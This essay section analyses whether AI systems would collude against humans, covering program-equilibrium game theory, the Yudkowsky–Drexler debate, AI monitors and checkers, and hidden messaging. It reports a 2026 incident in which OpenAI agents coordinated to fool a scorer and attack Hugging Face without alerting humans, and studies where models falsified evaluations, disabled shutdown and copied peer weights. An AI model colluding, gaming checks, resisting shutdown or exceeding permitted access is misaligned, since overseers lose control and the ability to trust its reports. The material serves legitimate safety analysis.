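Humans can ally with B only if it exists, they can reach it before A does, and it has more to gain from helping than from waiting. An early schemer facing replacement is more likely to meet the last condition than a powerful rival, because it loses its chance by waiting. A powerful rival often loses little by letting A and humans weaken each other, particularly if it doesn't expect the winner to grow stronger.

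B's help is worth getting if humans value it more than what they must promise B in return. If humans are pivotal, or close to it, siding with them gives B a good chance of winning, so they can promise it less. An AI that would be content with a small part of the future may accept a share that an AI with unlimited ambitions would refuse. Humans can also reduce how much they must promise by building a record of keeping their word to AI systems, but they have to do so before they need B.

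Safety, however, favors weaker allies, because those that could do most against A could also do most against humans. An AI system weaker than humans can still be very useful if it supplies information instead of fighting strength. For example, it might explain how A's instances signal to each other or point out where earlier systems had sabotaged safety research. Humans would keep the benefit of such help even if B later changed sides.

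These conditions may all hold for only a short time. *A taxonomy* describes a hypothetical future model that its developer can control almost perfectly, so no deal is needed. Then a sudden jump in capability makes the model or its successor too powerful to buy off, even with $100 billion. If progress were that fast, humans might have to make their offer before they had clear evidence that they needed an ally.

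## Whether AI systems would act together as a bloc

When system B chose between system A and humans, it never gave A more than a 0.5 chance of keeping its word. If B were certain that A would keep its word, humans would have to promise B twice the share they must promise at 0.5. When A is the stronger partner, that doubled share is more than the whole pot.

Some writers on AI safety expect capable AI systems to trust each other far more than they trust humans. The systems could then act as a bloc, and humans would face a single opponent with no third party to turn to.

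### The argument for a bloc

The argument is that AI systems with different goals would gain more by cooperating than by fighting each other, and that they would have ways of trusting each other that humans cannot share. On this view, they would settle their differences among themselves and leave humans out.

In *AGI Ruin*, his 2022 list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone, Yudkowsky imagines 20 superintelligences with different goals, plus humanity. He thinks the 20 would naturally cooperate with each other and not with humans, because humans can't reason reliably about a superintelligence's code and so can't join an agreement that depends on doing so.

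He applies this to plans for having AI systems check each other's work. In his example, one system designs molecular machines and secretly wants to fill the universe with staples, while the system that checks its designs secretly wants paperclips. The designer doesn't need to know what the checker wants. It can commit to giving half the universe to any checker that lets a dangerous design through, and a checker that can verify this commitment gains by staying silent. The designer could instead hide the code for a new AI in its design. The new AI would divide the universe between the two systems, which the checker would recognise but humans would not.

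The 20 superintelligences would gain little from taking humans' share. Dividing the pot equally among 20 gives each of them 5%, and dividing it among 21 gives each 4.8%. If a war would destroy more than 4.8% of the pot, they would do better to include humans, even if they were certain to win. The argument therefore depends on humans being unable to join the agreement and too weak to do much damage.

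Humans would be in a weaker bargaining position if AI systems acted as a bloc. Suppose five AI systems each have strength 1, humans have strength 2, and the odds follow the same squared-strength formula as before. Humans would beat any one system with probability 0.8, but all five together with probability 0.14. If war destroys 20% of the pot, fighting is worth 0.64 of the original pot to humans in the first case and 0.11 in the second, so a bloc making the final offer would have to leave them only 0.11.

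Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, questions the common argument that AI systems will balance one another if many companies and governments have them. He says this wouldn't help if the systems had different goals from humans and were willing to coordinate. The outcome would then depend on the total numbers and resources of AI systems and humans. He estimated in 2022 that whoever trained the first human-level system could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for a year, more than 100 times the number of people in the American armed forces.

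Karnofsky's answer assumes the disputed point, that the systems would coordinate. He says little about whether they would, only that it seems reasonably likely if developers train them in very similar ways. Whether rival AI systems would balance each other therefore depends on how they could come to trust each other.

### Programs that read each other's code

Game theorists have studied how players could come to trust each other by reading each other's code. Suppose two AI systems play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma that Salib and Goldstein used for humans and AI systems, with the payoffs divided by 1,000. Each system gets 3 if both keep a pact and 1 if both break it. If only one breaks it, that system gets 5 and the other gets 0. As before, both break the pact.

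In 2004 the game theorist Moshe Tennenholtz changed the rules so that each player submits a program, which can read the other player's program before it acts. Suppose A's program keeps the pact if B's program is an exact copy, and otherwise breaks the pact. If B submits the same program, both keep the pact and B gets 3. With any other program, B gets at most 1 because A's program breaks the pact. Neither player can gain by switching programs, and Tennenholtz called such a pair a program equilibrium.

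In Tennenholtz's equilibria, programs cooperate only if their code matches exactly. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer describe these equilibria as very brittle in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*. Two programs that behave identically would not cooperate with each other if their code differed by a single space.

In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), Mihály Barasz, Yudkowsky and their co-authors found a more flexible test. Their program FairBot keeps the pact if it finds a mathematical proof that the other program will keep the pact with it, and breaks the pact otherwise. No such proof exists when the other program always breaks the pact, so FairBot breaks it too and gets 1 instead of the 0 it would get by keeping it.

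Löb's theorem, a result in logic, shows why two FairBots don't get stuck even though each needs a proof about the other. The theorem applies to a formal system, which is a set of axioms and rules for proving statements. If the system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, it can prove the statement itself.

If the statement "both FairBots keep the pact" had a proof, each FairBot would find it and keep the pact, because the proof would show that the other would do so. The statement would then be true. The formal system can carry out this reasoning, so by Löb's theorem it can prove the statement. Both FairBots find that proof and keep the pact.

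FairBot also keeps the pact with a program that always keeps it, although it could get 5 by breaking it. The same paper describes a program called PrudentBot that breaks the pact in this case. PrudentBot keeps the pact only if it can prove both that the other program will keep it and that the other program would break a pact with an opponent that always breaks them.

| Opponent | FairBot gets | PrudentBot gets |
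|---|---|---|
| A copy of itself | 3 | 3 |
| A program that always keeps the pact | 3 | 5 |
| A program that always breaks the pact | 1 | 1 |

These programs would exclude humans without being hostile to them. Nobody can prove a theorem about what a particular person will do, so FairBot would break a pact even with someone who always kept pacts, leaving that person with 0.

A program can also test another by running it. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposed a program that, with some small probability such as 5%, keeps the pact without testing the other program. Otherwise it runs the other program to check whether that program would keep the pact, and does the same. When two of these programs meet, A runs B, B runs A, and so on, until one of them keeps the pact without testing. At 5%, this takes 20 steps on average. Every earlier step copies that choice, so both programs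 keep the pact.

Oesterheld compares this to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that begins by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. An opponent that always broke the pact would average only 1.2, compared with 3 if it kept the pact. Cooper and colleagues point out that programs that work by running their opponents respond the same way to any two opponents that act alike, so small differences in code don't matter.

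### Merging into a successor

*Trade or merge?* (Dai, 2008) compares AI systems to companies, which can cooperate by trading or by merging. Companies that trade have to bargain and enforce contracts. Merging avoids some of this, but the merged company has to keep its managers and staff working for its goals.

Two AI systems could avoid both kinds of cost by building a third. They would design it to maximise a weighted average of their goals and then transfer everything they own to it. They would need to verify the new system only while building it, which Dai thinks would be much easier than verifying what code an existing system is running. He suggests that any society of AI systems might voluntarily merge into one.

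Systems that could not merge in this way might instead modify themselves to share a combined goal, with a trusted third party checking that each had done so. But Dai notes that this process may stop when only two groups are left, because no third party remains. Two powerful AI groups could then have the same difficulty making a deal as humanity and a single AI system would.

In a later post, *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai considers what merging would mean for humans. The economist Robin Hanson had compared humans living among much more capable machines to people choosing a country to retire in. In his view, humans would be safe if the machines respected their property under the same laws that kept the peace among the machines. Dai replies that machines able to merge would not need laws to keep the peace among themselves, so humans could not count on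 those laws for protection.

Dai also points out that an AI system humans can shut down or change could hardly merge with one they can't. He sees this as a problem for safety, because controllable systems might lose out to those that can merge. But it also means that a bloc is harder to form while humans keep that control.

### Systems that reason alike

Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI alignment, describes how AI systems might conspire without exchanging a message. For any goal and situation, some choice is best. As AI systems get better at finding it, their reasoning should become more alike. Each could then predict the others by examining its own reasoning. A system that decided to conspire against humans and share the gains fairly could expect the others to decide the same.

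The prisoner's dilemma shows how much similarity this requires. Suppose A expects B to make the same choice with probability r. Keeping the pact is then worth 3r to A, and breaking it is worth r + 5(1 − r). Keeping it is better if r exceeds 5/7, or about 71%.

Many decision theorists reject this calculation because A's choice doesn't cause B's. Whatever B is going to do, A gets more by breaking the pact. Yudkowsky and others defend a different approach, in which an agent chooses as though it were also deciding for every agent that reasons as it does. If capable AI systems didn't adopt this approach, similar reasoning would lead them all to break the pact.

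Even systems that adopted it might not be similar enough. Two systems can use equally good methods and still reach different conclusions because one is stronger, knows more or has a better offer from humans. They would also have to settle on the same plan at the same time. Humans would be outside the arrangement in any case, because they and the AI systems could not predict each other well enough.

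### A version that needs only conversation

Ruthenis finds these methods plausible but thinks the conclusion holds without them. Rival oligarchs and colonial powers have often hated each other and still exploited weaker people together. He attributes this cooperation to how often the rivals talk to each other.

In his example, two hostile industrial nations arrive in a tribe's territory. A member of the tribe offers to help one nation trap the other in return for protection and a share of the wealth. The nation considers the offer, which is reasonable. But the two nations meet each other far more often than they meet the tribe, to discuss trade, borders and much else. The nation that received the offer hints at it to gain an advantage in those talks. Its rival becomes suspicious, which makes the trap less useful, and then proposes a better deal that leaves the tribe out.

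The partition of Africa fits this account well. The Haudenosaunee fit it less well, since they kept two empires competing for their support for half a century even though the empires could also talk to each other. Frequent talks with B would help system A discover and beat the humans' offer, but would not by themselves give B more reason to trust A. If humans were the stronger partner and B's trust in A remained at 0.5, the humans could still outbid A.

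At least at first, AI systems would also have to communicate over channels that humans own and can record. Ruthenis expects them to get around this by hiding messages in ordinary text or code, for instance through slight changes of wording. Limiting what the systems can send each other would be a more direct defence than reading everything they write.

### Whether AI systems could read each other

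FairBot's code shows exactly how it will decide. Current AI systems are built on trained neural networks, which consist of billions of numbers with no readable description of the system's goals. *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well*, a 2023 forum post, compares AI systems reading each other's code to people trying to coordinate by looking at each other's brain scans. The post argues that AI systems would need much better methods of interpreting networks to coordinate this way.

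Yudkowsky agrees that humans have no idea what happens inside AI systems' neural networks. His argument requires AI systems to become much better than humans at reading these networks. If they did, humans might ask one system for the tools to read the others. Ruthenis replies that a misaligned system would have no reason to help and could give humans a false method that they couldn't check.

A can run a network without understanding it, so Oesterheld's method seems better suited to neural networks than FairBot's. But A would need a complete copy of B, and some assurance that this copy was the version that would later act. B might also behave well only because it suspected a test. *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well* similarly argues that AI systems would find it hard to confine and test another AI for the same reasons humans do. Developers would have the advantage at first, since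 they hold complete copies of their own systems and can run them thousands of times.

*If Anyone Builds It* suggests that two AI systems could redesign themselves so that each could see the other was trustworthy, or supervise the building of a third system that both trusted. Humans could not join in, because they couldn't design such a mind or tell an honest design from one that would cheat them.

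This may be right about AI systems that are free to redesign themselves, but systems under human control would not be. Ruthenis accepts that they could not build a joint successor while humans were in charge. They would have to defeat humans first and trust each other to share power afterwards. If the war left one system much stronger than another, the stronger one might no longer want to merge on the agreed terms. AI systems would then face the same kind of commitment problem with each other as with humans, unless they already had a way to bind themselves to the deal.

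### Dividing what they win

Even AI systems that trusted each other perfectly would still have to settle how to divide what they won. Tennenholtz proved that programs that read each other can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each player at least what it could guarantee itself alone. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player can guarantee itself 1. One possible agreement requires B always to cooperate but lets A defect half the time, which gives A an average of 4 and B an average of 1.5. B would accept this if the alternative were 1, but would prefer that both always cooperate, which gives each 3, or that the roles be reversed.

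Being able to make commitments could prevent an agreement. If A and B both submit programs that demand a payoff of 4, each program reads the other's demand and breaks the pact, and A and B both get 1. Better predictions would help AI systems agree on who would win a fight, which would remove one cause of war, but would not help them choose among the many acceptable deals.

Merging has a similar difficulty. Suppose A and B build a successor that gives A's goal a weight of 0.6 and B's a weight of 0.4, and that every unit of resources is equally useful for either goal. If the successor spends a share x of its resources on A's goal, it achieves 0.6x + 0.4(1 − x). This is highest when x is 1, so the successor spends everything on A's goal and nothing on B's.

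The result would be different if each extra unit of resources mattered less than the last. For example, if the value of resources to each system rose with their square root, the successor would give A about 69% and B about 31%. When neither goal has diminishing returns, B could insist on a fixed share of resources or on a lottery over whose goal the successor would pursue, but the two systems would still have to agree on the share or the odds.

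A settlement is possible despite these obstacles, since humans often divide gains without a perfect rule. But the obstacles give humans time and something to offer. If A and B each demand 60% of the pot, a human offer to either could break the deadlock.

Humans might also be represented in a settlement among AI systems if some of those systems were aligned. Methods that let misaligned systems verify each other's goals would also help aligned systems find each other. If two of 20 equally strong systems were aligned and the group divided resources equally, a tenth of the resources would go to goals that humans share. But a successor that maximised the sum of the systems' goals might devote everything to goals that humans don't share, for the same reason that B got nothing in the example.

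### Holding a large group together

In his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*, the engineer Eric Drexler disputes the claim that superintelligent systems would inevitably collude. He argues that collusion depends on conditions that developers can control.

| Makes collusion easier | Makes collusion harder |
|---|---|
| Few systems | Many systems |
| A plot can succeed without some of them | A single defector can stop it |
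| Similar histories and goals | Different histories and opposed goals |
| Free communication | Limited channels |
| Repeated decisions and visible actions | Single decisions that others can barely observe |
| Common knowledge of the situation | Little shared knowledge |

Drexler thinks developers would often want the conditions in the right-hand column anyway. Several competing systems can suggest better answers than one, and varied critics catch more mistakes. A model that stays the same between tasks and doesn't remember earlier ones gives more stable results.

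The number of systems matters less than whether a plot needs all of them. Suppose each system would join a plot with probability 0.5, independently of the others. The table compares a plot that needs every system with one that needs only five.

| Number of systems | Chance that all join | Chance that at least five join |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3% | 3% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 62% |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 99% |

Adding AI systems helps greatly if any one of them can expose a plot, which may be the case when they check a dangerous design. But it hurts if five of them can overpower everyone else, as may happen in a rebellion by systems that control weapons or factories.

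Adding checkers would also reduce the reward needed to persuade one of them to inform on the others. In Yudkowsky's example, the designer and one checker would each get half the universe. If the plot had a 50% chance of success, it would be worth 25% of the universe to the checker. With ten checkers, an equal division would leave each party with about 9%, so the plot would be worth less than 5% to each of them. Humans would need to offer only one checker slightly more than that, provided that it trusted them to keep their promise.

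*What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?* (If Anyone Builds It) uses an analogy to argue that rewarding AIs for reporting each other's plots would fail. A few children rule a city of sociopaths and use a chest of treasure to reward anyone who reports a plot. This works only until the sociopaths can take the chest. A reward gives an AI little reason to report a plot if the other systems could carry it out anyway.

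According to the same page, misaligned AI systems would be most tempted to collude when they had nearly finished helping humans build an aligned superintelligence. Once humans had one, these systems would never get another chance at power. They would therefore have the same motive to attack as the declining side in a preventive war.

### Yudkowsky's exchange with Drexler

Yudkowsky replied to Drexler in an online discussion. He wrote that if 20 entities far smarter than humans could all do better by cooperating, it would be hubris to think humans could make them betray each other. He added that the entities might well find a strategy nobody had anticipated.

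Drexler didn't consider this an argument against his proposal. He had claimed only that some arrangements of AI systems would resist collusion, so refuting him would require showing that every arrangement failed, rather than giving examples of some that did.

Yudkowsky conceded that there must be some possible set of superintelligences in which one would betray the others, but doubted that developers could find it with current training methods. He also accepted that developers might keep weaker systems from cooperating, but asked what those systems could do to prevent stronger ones from destroying the world six months later. Drexler proposed using the weaker systems to design defences, plan strategy and test those plans against simulated opponents. Defenders could then build up large physical resources before stronger systems arrived.

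By this stage they disagreed less about collusion than about whether AI systems too limited to collude could do enough useful work before more capable ones appeared. Drexler is right that a single arrangement that reliably prevented collusion would disprove the claim that collusion is inevitable. But humans would need that arrangement to last. Companies might connect the systems to the internet, give them memories or replace varied critics with copies of one good model, because each change could save money or increase profits.

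Yudkowsky also raised the concern that AI systems have to learn how other minds deceive in order to detect deception in each other. He would rather build a system that thinks only about an engineering problem, with an alarm that sounds if it starts thinking about minds at all. Such a system would lack the knowledge needed to conspire, but it also couldn't be used to catch other AI systems deceiving people.

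### Varied designs and national loyalties

Goldstein expects AI systems to learn to act collectively in stages. They might begin with strikes at companies that use AI workers, then pool money for research that benefits AI systems. Later they could vote on common decisions, pay for their own police and tax one another. Digital payments and online polls would make this easier, and they could use cyberattacks to punish systems that refused to contribute.

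If a bloc developed this way, humans would see many signs of it before it could rival a state. But Goldstein adds that AI systems would not need a government to fight a war. Loosely coordinated systems could wage a guerrilla campaign, especially in a state with weak institutions.

Goldstein takes an example from the economist Thomas Schelling to show how much coordination matters. Twenty people could overpower a man with six bullets if they rushed him together, but he can hold them off because each fears being one of the first six. Goldstein's proposals for varied designs and national ties aim to keep AI systems, like the twenty people, from acting together.

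Varied designs would weaken several of the routes to a bloc. Systems that reason differently have less basis for predicting each other and would find it harder to interpret each other's networks. But designs can become more alike as developers copy successful methods and train their systems on much of the same text. Yudkowsky would also expect sufficiently capable systems to overcome any difference in design, just as people with different languages learn to negotiate.

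Goldstein suggests tying AI systems to particular states through a strong national identity, perhaps supported by some legal and political rights. National loyalty has divided human blocs before. The German and French socialist parties had pledged to oppose a war between their countries, but in August 1914 both voted to fund it.

That example also shows the danger of the proposal, since AI systems loyal to rival states might refuse to unite against humans but still help those states fight each other. Developers would also need to know the loyalty was real, because a misaligned system could pretend to be patriotic while waiting for a chance to join a bloc. Legal rights might be more reliable than trained loyalty, because they would give even a selfish system something to lose.

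Goldstein also considers giving AI systems their own territory, perhaps in Antarctica, and possibly a democratic government, to make it easier to limit a war. This would give humans someone to negotiate with, but it would also give AI systems institutions for collective action, which his other proposals try to prevent. Humans would have to decide whether they would be safer facing many disorganised AI systems or one government that could keep its promises.

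### Blocs that need no agreement

AI systems could also act together because they came from the same source, like the millions of copies that Salib and Goldstein treat as one decision-maker. If every copy wanted the same thing for the world, such as the most paperclips possible, they would have nothing to divide and little reason to betray each other. They could then cooperate without proving anything about each other's code or building a successor.

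Copies with selfish goals, each wanting its own reward or survival, would be rivals despite having identical code, and would need an agreement as much as strangers would. In a discussion below *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well*, a reader imagines billions of digital copies of the mathematician John von Neumann deciding that they should be in charge. The post's author replies that cooperation isn't trivial even between near-copies, and expects most of them to end up working for whichever humans created them or worked with them most closely.

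The post also disputes the idea that similar training would unite AI systems from different developers. Humans are even more alike, with much the same brains and needs, yet they still fight each other. But one trait people share is caring most about themselves and their own families, which sets them against each other. Similar training would unite AI systems only if it gave them similar goals for the world or made them reason alike.

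Many defences against a bloc formed by negotiation would do little against copies that share a goal. Humans can't easily bribe one copy to inform on the rest, because it already wants what the others want. Adding more copies as critics doesn't help either. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of being willing to join a plot, and all its copies decide alike. The chance that 20 copies would all join is then also 50%. For 20 independent systems, each with the same 50% chance, it is about one in a million.

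Drexler accepts that humans should sometimes treat many copies as a single source of information, but he thinks some restrictions would still work. Copies would find it hard to act at the same moment without a shared clock, or to respond together to events if they received no new information in common. Developers could also save a model's state, run it again with small changes and see when its behaviour altered. If they caught one copy planning to betray them, they would have good reason to suspect all the others.

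## How current AI systems treat one another

Copies of an AI system that share a goal can act as a bloc without making an agreement, while rivals would have to trust each other and divide what they won. Most of the evidence from current AI systems concerns copies. In the largest known case, in July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

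### The Hugging Face incident

The agents were taking part in an internal test of hacking ability. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a research model that the company used only internally drove most of the incident. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, sent two of its staff and a Redwood Research employee to OpenAI for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports what they found in the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning.

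OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a benchmark called ExploitGym, where each agent has to break into a target program through one particular flaw. The benchmark's developers estimate that 30–40% of the targets can't be broken into that way, so the task was impossible for many of the agents.

OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from each other, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate. Between 8 and 13 July they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. They shared information or ideas in about 37,000 messages, and asked questions or made requests in about 19,000. They put much of their work into finding a general way to fool the automated scorer that would decide whether each agent had passed. About 700 agents later attacked Hugging Face.

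The agents organised themselves quickly. One handed out work to hundreds of others, and nine of the 30 agents METR sampled had at some point taken on work that originated with it. Agents let each other veto risky steps. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, at least 19 published cryptographic keys so that others could check who had written their messages. These safeguards often failed. One agent allowed about 40 seconds for vetoes before going ahead, and another seems to have trusted a signed message without checking the signature.

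METR looked at the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. An agent could have several motives.

| Motive for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
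| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

METR concluded that the agents were trying mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and less to steal answers. This conclusion relied on an AI system's classification of the agents' motives, which the investigators did not have time to check carefully. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the right answers, but they believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating, a check OpenAI did not have in place.

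### Refusals and sacrifices

Most of the 500 or so agents that took no part in the attack were probably not objecting to it. Over 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began joined it, which leaves at most about 53 that could have seen it begin and stayed out. Many of the other agents that stayed out had probably stopped running, since OpenAI had given agents very different budgets.

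One agent refused on principle after it recognised the activity as malicious. Another continued the attack but would not delete or restart Hugging Face's machines. A third wanted to email the owner of a private dataset and asked the board for consent. A fourth vetoed this as social engineering (manipulating a person into giving access), and the third complied. So the agents could restrain each other, but they rarely did. One agent knew the attack was out of bounds but reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

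Only three to six agents considered alerting humans, and none did so. Some thought reporting was not their task, and some saw no way to do it and did not look for one. Others reported problems to the message board, as if it were the proper authority. For a human overseer this may be the most worrying finding, because even agents with doubts were no use as informants. But METR also found very little reasoning about how to hide from humans. The agents aimed their deception mostly at the scorer and at automated security checks.

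Some agents gave up their own chance of passing to help the group, for instance by running experiments that could crash their own systems. Many volunteers thought that the scorer would disqualify them anyway. Suppose a volunteer has a 2% chance of passing, and its experiment would raise the chances of 300 other agents by one percentage point each. The volunteer would give up 0.02 expected passes, and the others would gain a total of three. It would still run the experiment if it valued another agent's pass at only 1% of its own.

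Agents with more to lose were less generous. One agent was the first to propose a kind of risky experiment and planned to run it, but removed it minutes before submitting because it decided that the danger to its own task outweighed the benefit. Another tried to delay an experiment it had promised to run, until a third agent pressed it to keep its word. But METR saw no free-riding, and most agents shared their discoveries without asking for anything in return.

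A good method of cheating is unusually easy to share because the others can still use it after one agent has used it to pass, so the agents never had to divide anything. About 95% of them were copies of a single model, and most of the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a public OpenAI model. Their 700 decisions to join are therefore much weaker evidence than 700 independent decisions, and may be closer to one decision that copies repeated under slightly different conditions.

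Training may also explain some of the cooperation. One researcher told METR that developers had trained the agents to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, but METR did not investigate this further. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports OpenAI's conclusion that alignment had failed as much as security had, and that the behaviour had emerged more than two months before the attack. METR notes that agents from other companies have also set up improvised message boards.

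### Protecting a peer from shutdown

The agents in the incident had something to gain from each other. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026), Potter and colleagues asked whether a model would protect another AI when it had nothing to gain by doing so. They tested eight models from six developers, including GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.1.

In each experiment, the model works for a fictional company and receives a task that affects a second AI agent, its peer. In one, the model has to grade the peer's financial results. The results deserve a C, and company policy is to shut down any agent that gets one. In another, the model has to move files off a server that the company is about to retire, but only files from 2025 or later. The peer's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, date from 2024, so the model should leave them behind.

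The researchers looked for four kinds of misconduct: falsifying an evaluation, switching off the shutdown mechanism, obeying only when monitored, and copying the peer's weights to another server. All eight models protected their peers in some of these ways, at rates of up to 99%. Dawn Song, who led the research, told Fortune (*AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, 2026) that the prompt did not mention protecting the peer, and that the models learned of the relationship from documents they came across during the task.

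The models also received a score of 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of 10 for how the peer had treated them in earlier trust games. They protected even uncooperative peers, though less than cooperative ones. A model was also more likely to resist its own shutdown when a peer was present.

In one respect, these results fit the idea of a bloc better than the Hugging Face incident does. The model and its peer shared no task, and the model would have lost nothing by doing what the company asked. In the monitoring experiment, disobeying was even risky for the model, because the company threatened to retrain or replace evaluators that broke its policy.

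However, the two agents usually came from the same model family and had names such as "Gemini Agent 1" and "Gemini Agent 2". A model that spares another AI from shutdown may also be avoiding harm to a colleague rather than favoring AIs. *Peer preservation in LLMs*, an independent replication published on the forum LessWrong, tested this by replacing the peer with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. Across four models, protection of the human did not differ significantly from protection of the AI.

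That is strong evidence against a special loyalty among AI systems, but it does not rule out a modest one. The replication ran 50 trials for each combination of model, scenario and peer history. If a model misbehaved about half the time, its rates for humans and AI systems would have to differ by about 20 percentage points to be distinguishable from chance. The two outcomes also differ in severity, because a person who loses a job survives. A model that protected humans and AI systems equally might therefore care more about the humans, or might not weigh the harm at all.

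The replication confirmed the main effect on five models, though the size of the effect sometimes differed greatly from the original. Its rates for GPT 5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the originals, but those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. When Potter and colleagues ran Gemini 3 Flash again with the same set-up, they could not reproduce their own figures either, perhaps because Google had changed the model.

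More capable models may not protect their peers more. In the Qwen3.5 family, which ranges from 2 billion to 397 billion parameters, misconduct generally fell as models grew, though not steadily. Longer reasoning increased misconduct in Gemini 3 Flash and reduced it in GPT 5.2 and Kimi K2.5. In 99% of the cases where Kimi K2.5 protected a peer, its written reasoning contained both an acknowledgement of the conflict with its instructions and a justification for ignoring them.

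Claude Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 sometimes openly refused the task because they considered the peer's shutdown unethical. This still obstructs the company, but a manager can see a refusal and give the job to someone else. A bloc that intended to take power would need members that hid what they were doing.

The wording of the prompts could also explain part of the effect. Fortune notes that Google DeepMind researchers traced earlier findings of self-preservation largely to prompts that stressed the model's goal. Potter and colleagues' standard prompt tells the model that it doesn't need permission to complete its task. Their follow-up, *Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models*, includes a version without this prompt. Another version replaces the peer's weights with a customer database, to check whether models would rescue any valuable file. Potter and colleagues also reproduced the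 behaviour in Gemini CLI and OpenCode, two tools that programmers use for real work.

### A preference for AI-written text

AI systems could unknowingly favour each other. In *AI–AI bias* (PNAS, 2025), Laurito and colleagues asked language models to choose between two products, two scientific papers or two films, one described by a human and the other by a language model. The models chose the item with the AI-written description more often than human judges did, and the gap was widest for products.

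The preference extended to text from other developers' models, so it did not depend on an AI recognising its own copies. The models may not even have recognised the text as AI-written, and may have liked it because it was in a style that training had taught them to produce. Only a small group of human judges took part, so it is hard to say how much of the preference reflected better writing.

A preference for the style of AI-written text could put people at a disadvantage if companies used AI systems to choose suppliers or job applicants, though it would not lead AI systems to rebel together. People might respond to the disadvantage by having AI systems write for them. In a negotiation, an AI mediator with this bias might favour the side whose proposals an AI had drafted. Humans on the other side could remove that advantage by using an AI to draft their own.

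### Games in which each system has its own payoff

Repeated games come closer to the situation of rivals, because each player wants a high score for itself. Suppose two AI systems play the earlier prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, another round follows with probability w, and one betrayal ends cooperation for good. Cooperating earns 3 points a round, for an expected total of 3 / (1 − w). Betraying earns 5 points once and 1 in each later round, for an expected total of 5 + w / (1 − w). Cooperating is better if w is above 0.5, so even selfish players can cooperate if they expect to meet again.

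Language models differ in how they play repeated games in which each player can cooperate or defect. In *Playing repeated games with large language models* (2025), Akata and colleagues found that if GPT-4's partner defected once, GPT-4 defected in every later round. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025), Payne and Alloui-Cros ran tournaments with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Google's models exploited partners that were too trusting. OpenAI's kept cooperating even against hostile opponents, which badly hurt their own results, and Anthropic's model was the most forgiving.

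Copies of one model can fail to cooperate when each tries to maximise its own score. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024), Vallinder and Hughes put copies of a single model into a group where each could give up some of its own resources to give another a larger benefit. Successful strategies passed to the next generation. Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet became much more cooperative than groups of Gemini 1.5 Flash, and groups of GPT-4o did worst. These are old models, but the result still matters for the argument about copies, because it shows that copies with the same weights can still have different interests.

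In pricing experiments, cooperation between sellers harms customers, who are outside the game. Two sellers both gain by keeping prices high, although either could earn more for a while by undercutting the other. In 2020 the economist Emilio Calvano and his colleagues showed that simple learning algorithms could reach high prices without communicating. The algorithms punished price cuts and then gradually returned to the high price.

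In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) gave GPT-4 agents control of competing firms' prices and asked each to maximise its own firm's long-run profit. The agents settled on prices above the competitive level, although nobody had told them to collude. Small changes in the wording of the instructions moved prices considerably, and the agents' written plans included the aim of avoiding a price war.

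This is the best experimental parallel to rivals uniting against a third party, since the sellers had separate profits and customers paid for their cooperation. But human companies collude for the same reasons, so the experiment doesn't show that AI systems prefer each other to humans. High prices also depend on the threat of future punishment. A joint attack on humans might leave one AI system strong enough to do without the other, and it could then break their pact without being punished later.

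### When one model reports on another

The transcripts in the Hugging Face investigation were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, although copies of the same model had taken part in the attack. The analysis agents reported a great deal of incriminating evidence, including 96 transcripts in which agents had falsified the record of their own actions, mostly as small tests.

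The same agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. One attacker had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-looking description, and the analysis agent did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analysis agent to review the case, it suggested that the first might have overstated how serious the behaviour was, partly because the attacker had obtained the message board's approval. METR found no clear case of GPT-5.6 Sol lying in its analysis but was not confident that it would have noticed.

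A model that never volunteers a report may therefore still provide one when a human asks. The analysis agents were assigned to look for misconduct, had a human to read their findings, and had nothing to lose by reporting them. None of this was true of the attackers. Clear instructions and an easy way to contact a human might have produced some reports in July, though the agents' deference to the message board suggests that many would still have kept quiet.

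Even so, human overseers should be careful about using copies of a model to check one another's analysis, because copies may overlook the same things. A model from another developer might be a better check, unless its training gave it the same blind spots.

### Separating teamwork from a bloc

In most of this evidence, the AI systems either shared an interest or gave up very little for each other.

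| Evidence | One developer or several? | Did they share a task? | What siding with humans would have cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face attack | One | Similar tasks and the same scorer | Probable failure, for agents with impossible tasks |
| Peer preservation, standard version | One in each pair | No | Nothing for the model, shutdown for its peer |
| Preference for AI-written text | Several | No | Nothing |
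| GPT-4 pricing agents | One | No, each had its own profits | Lower profits |
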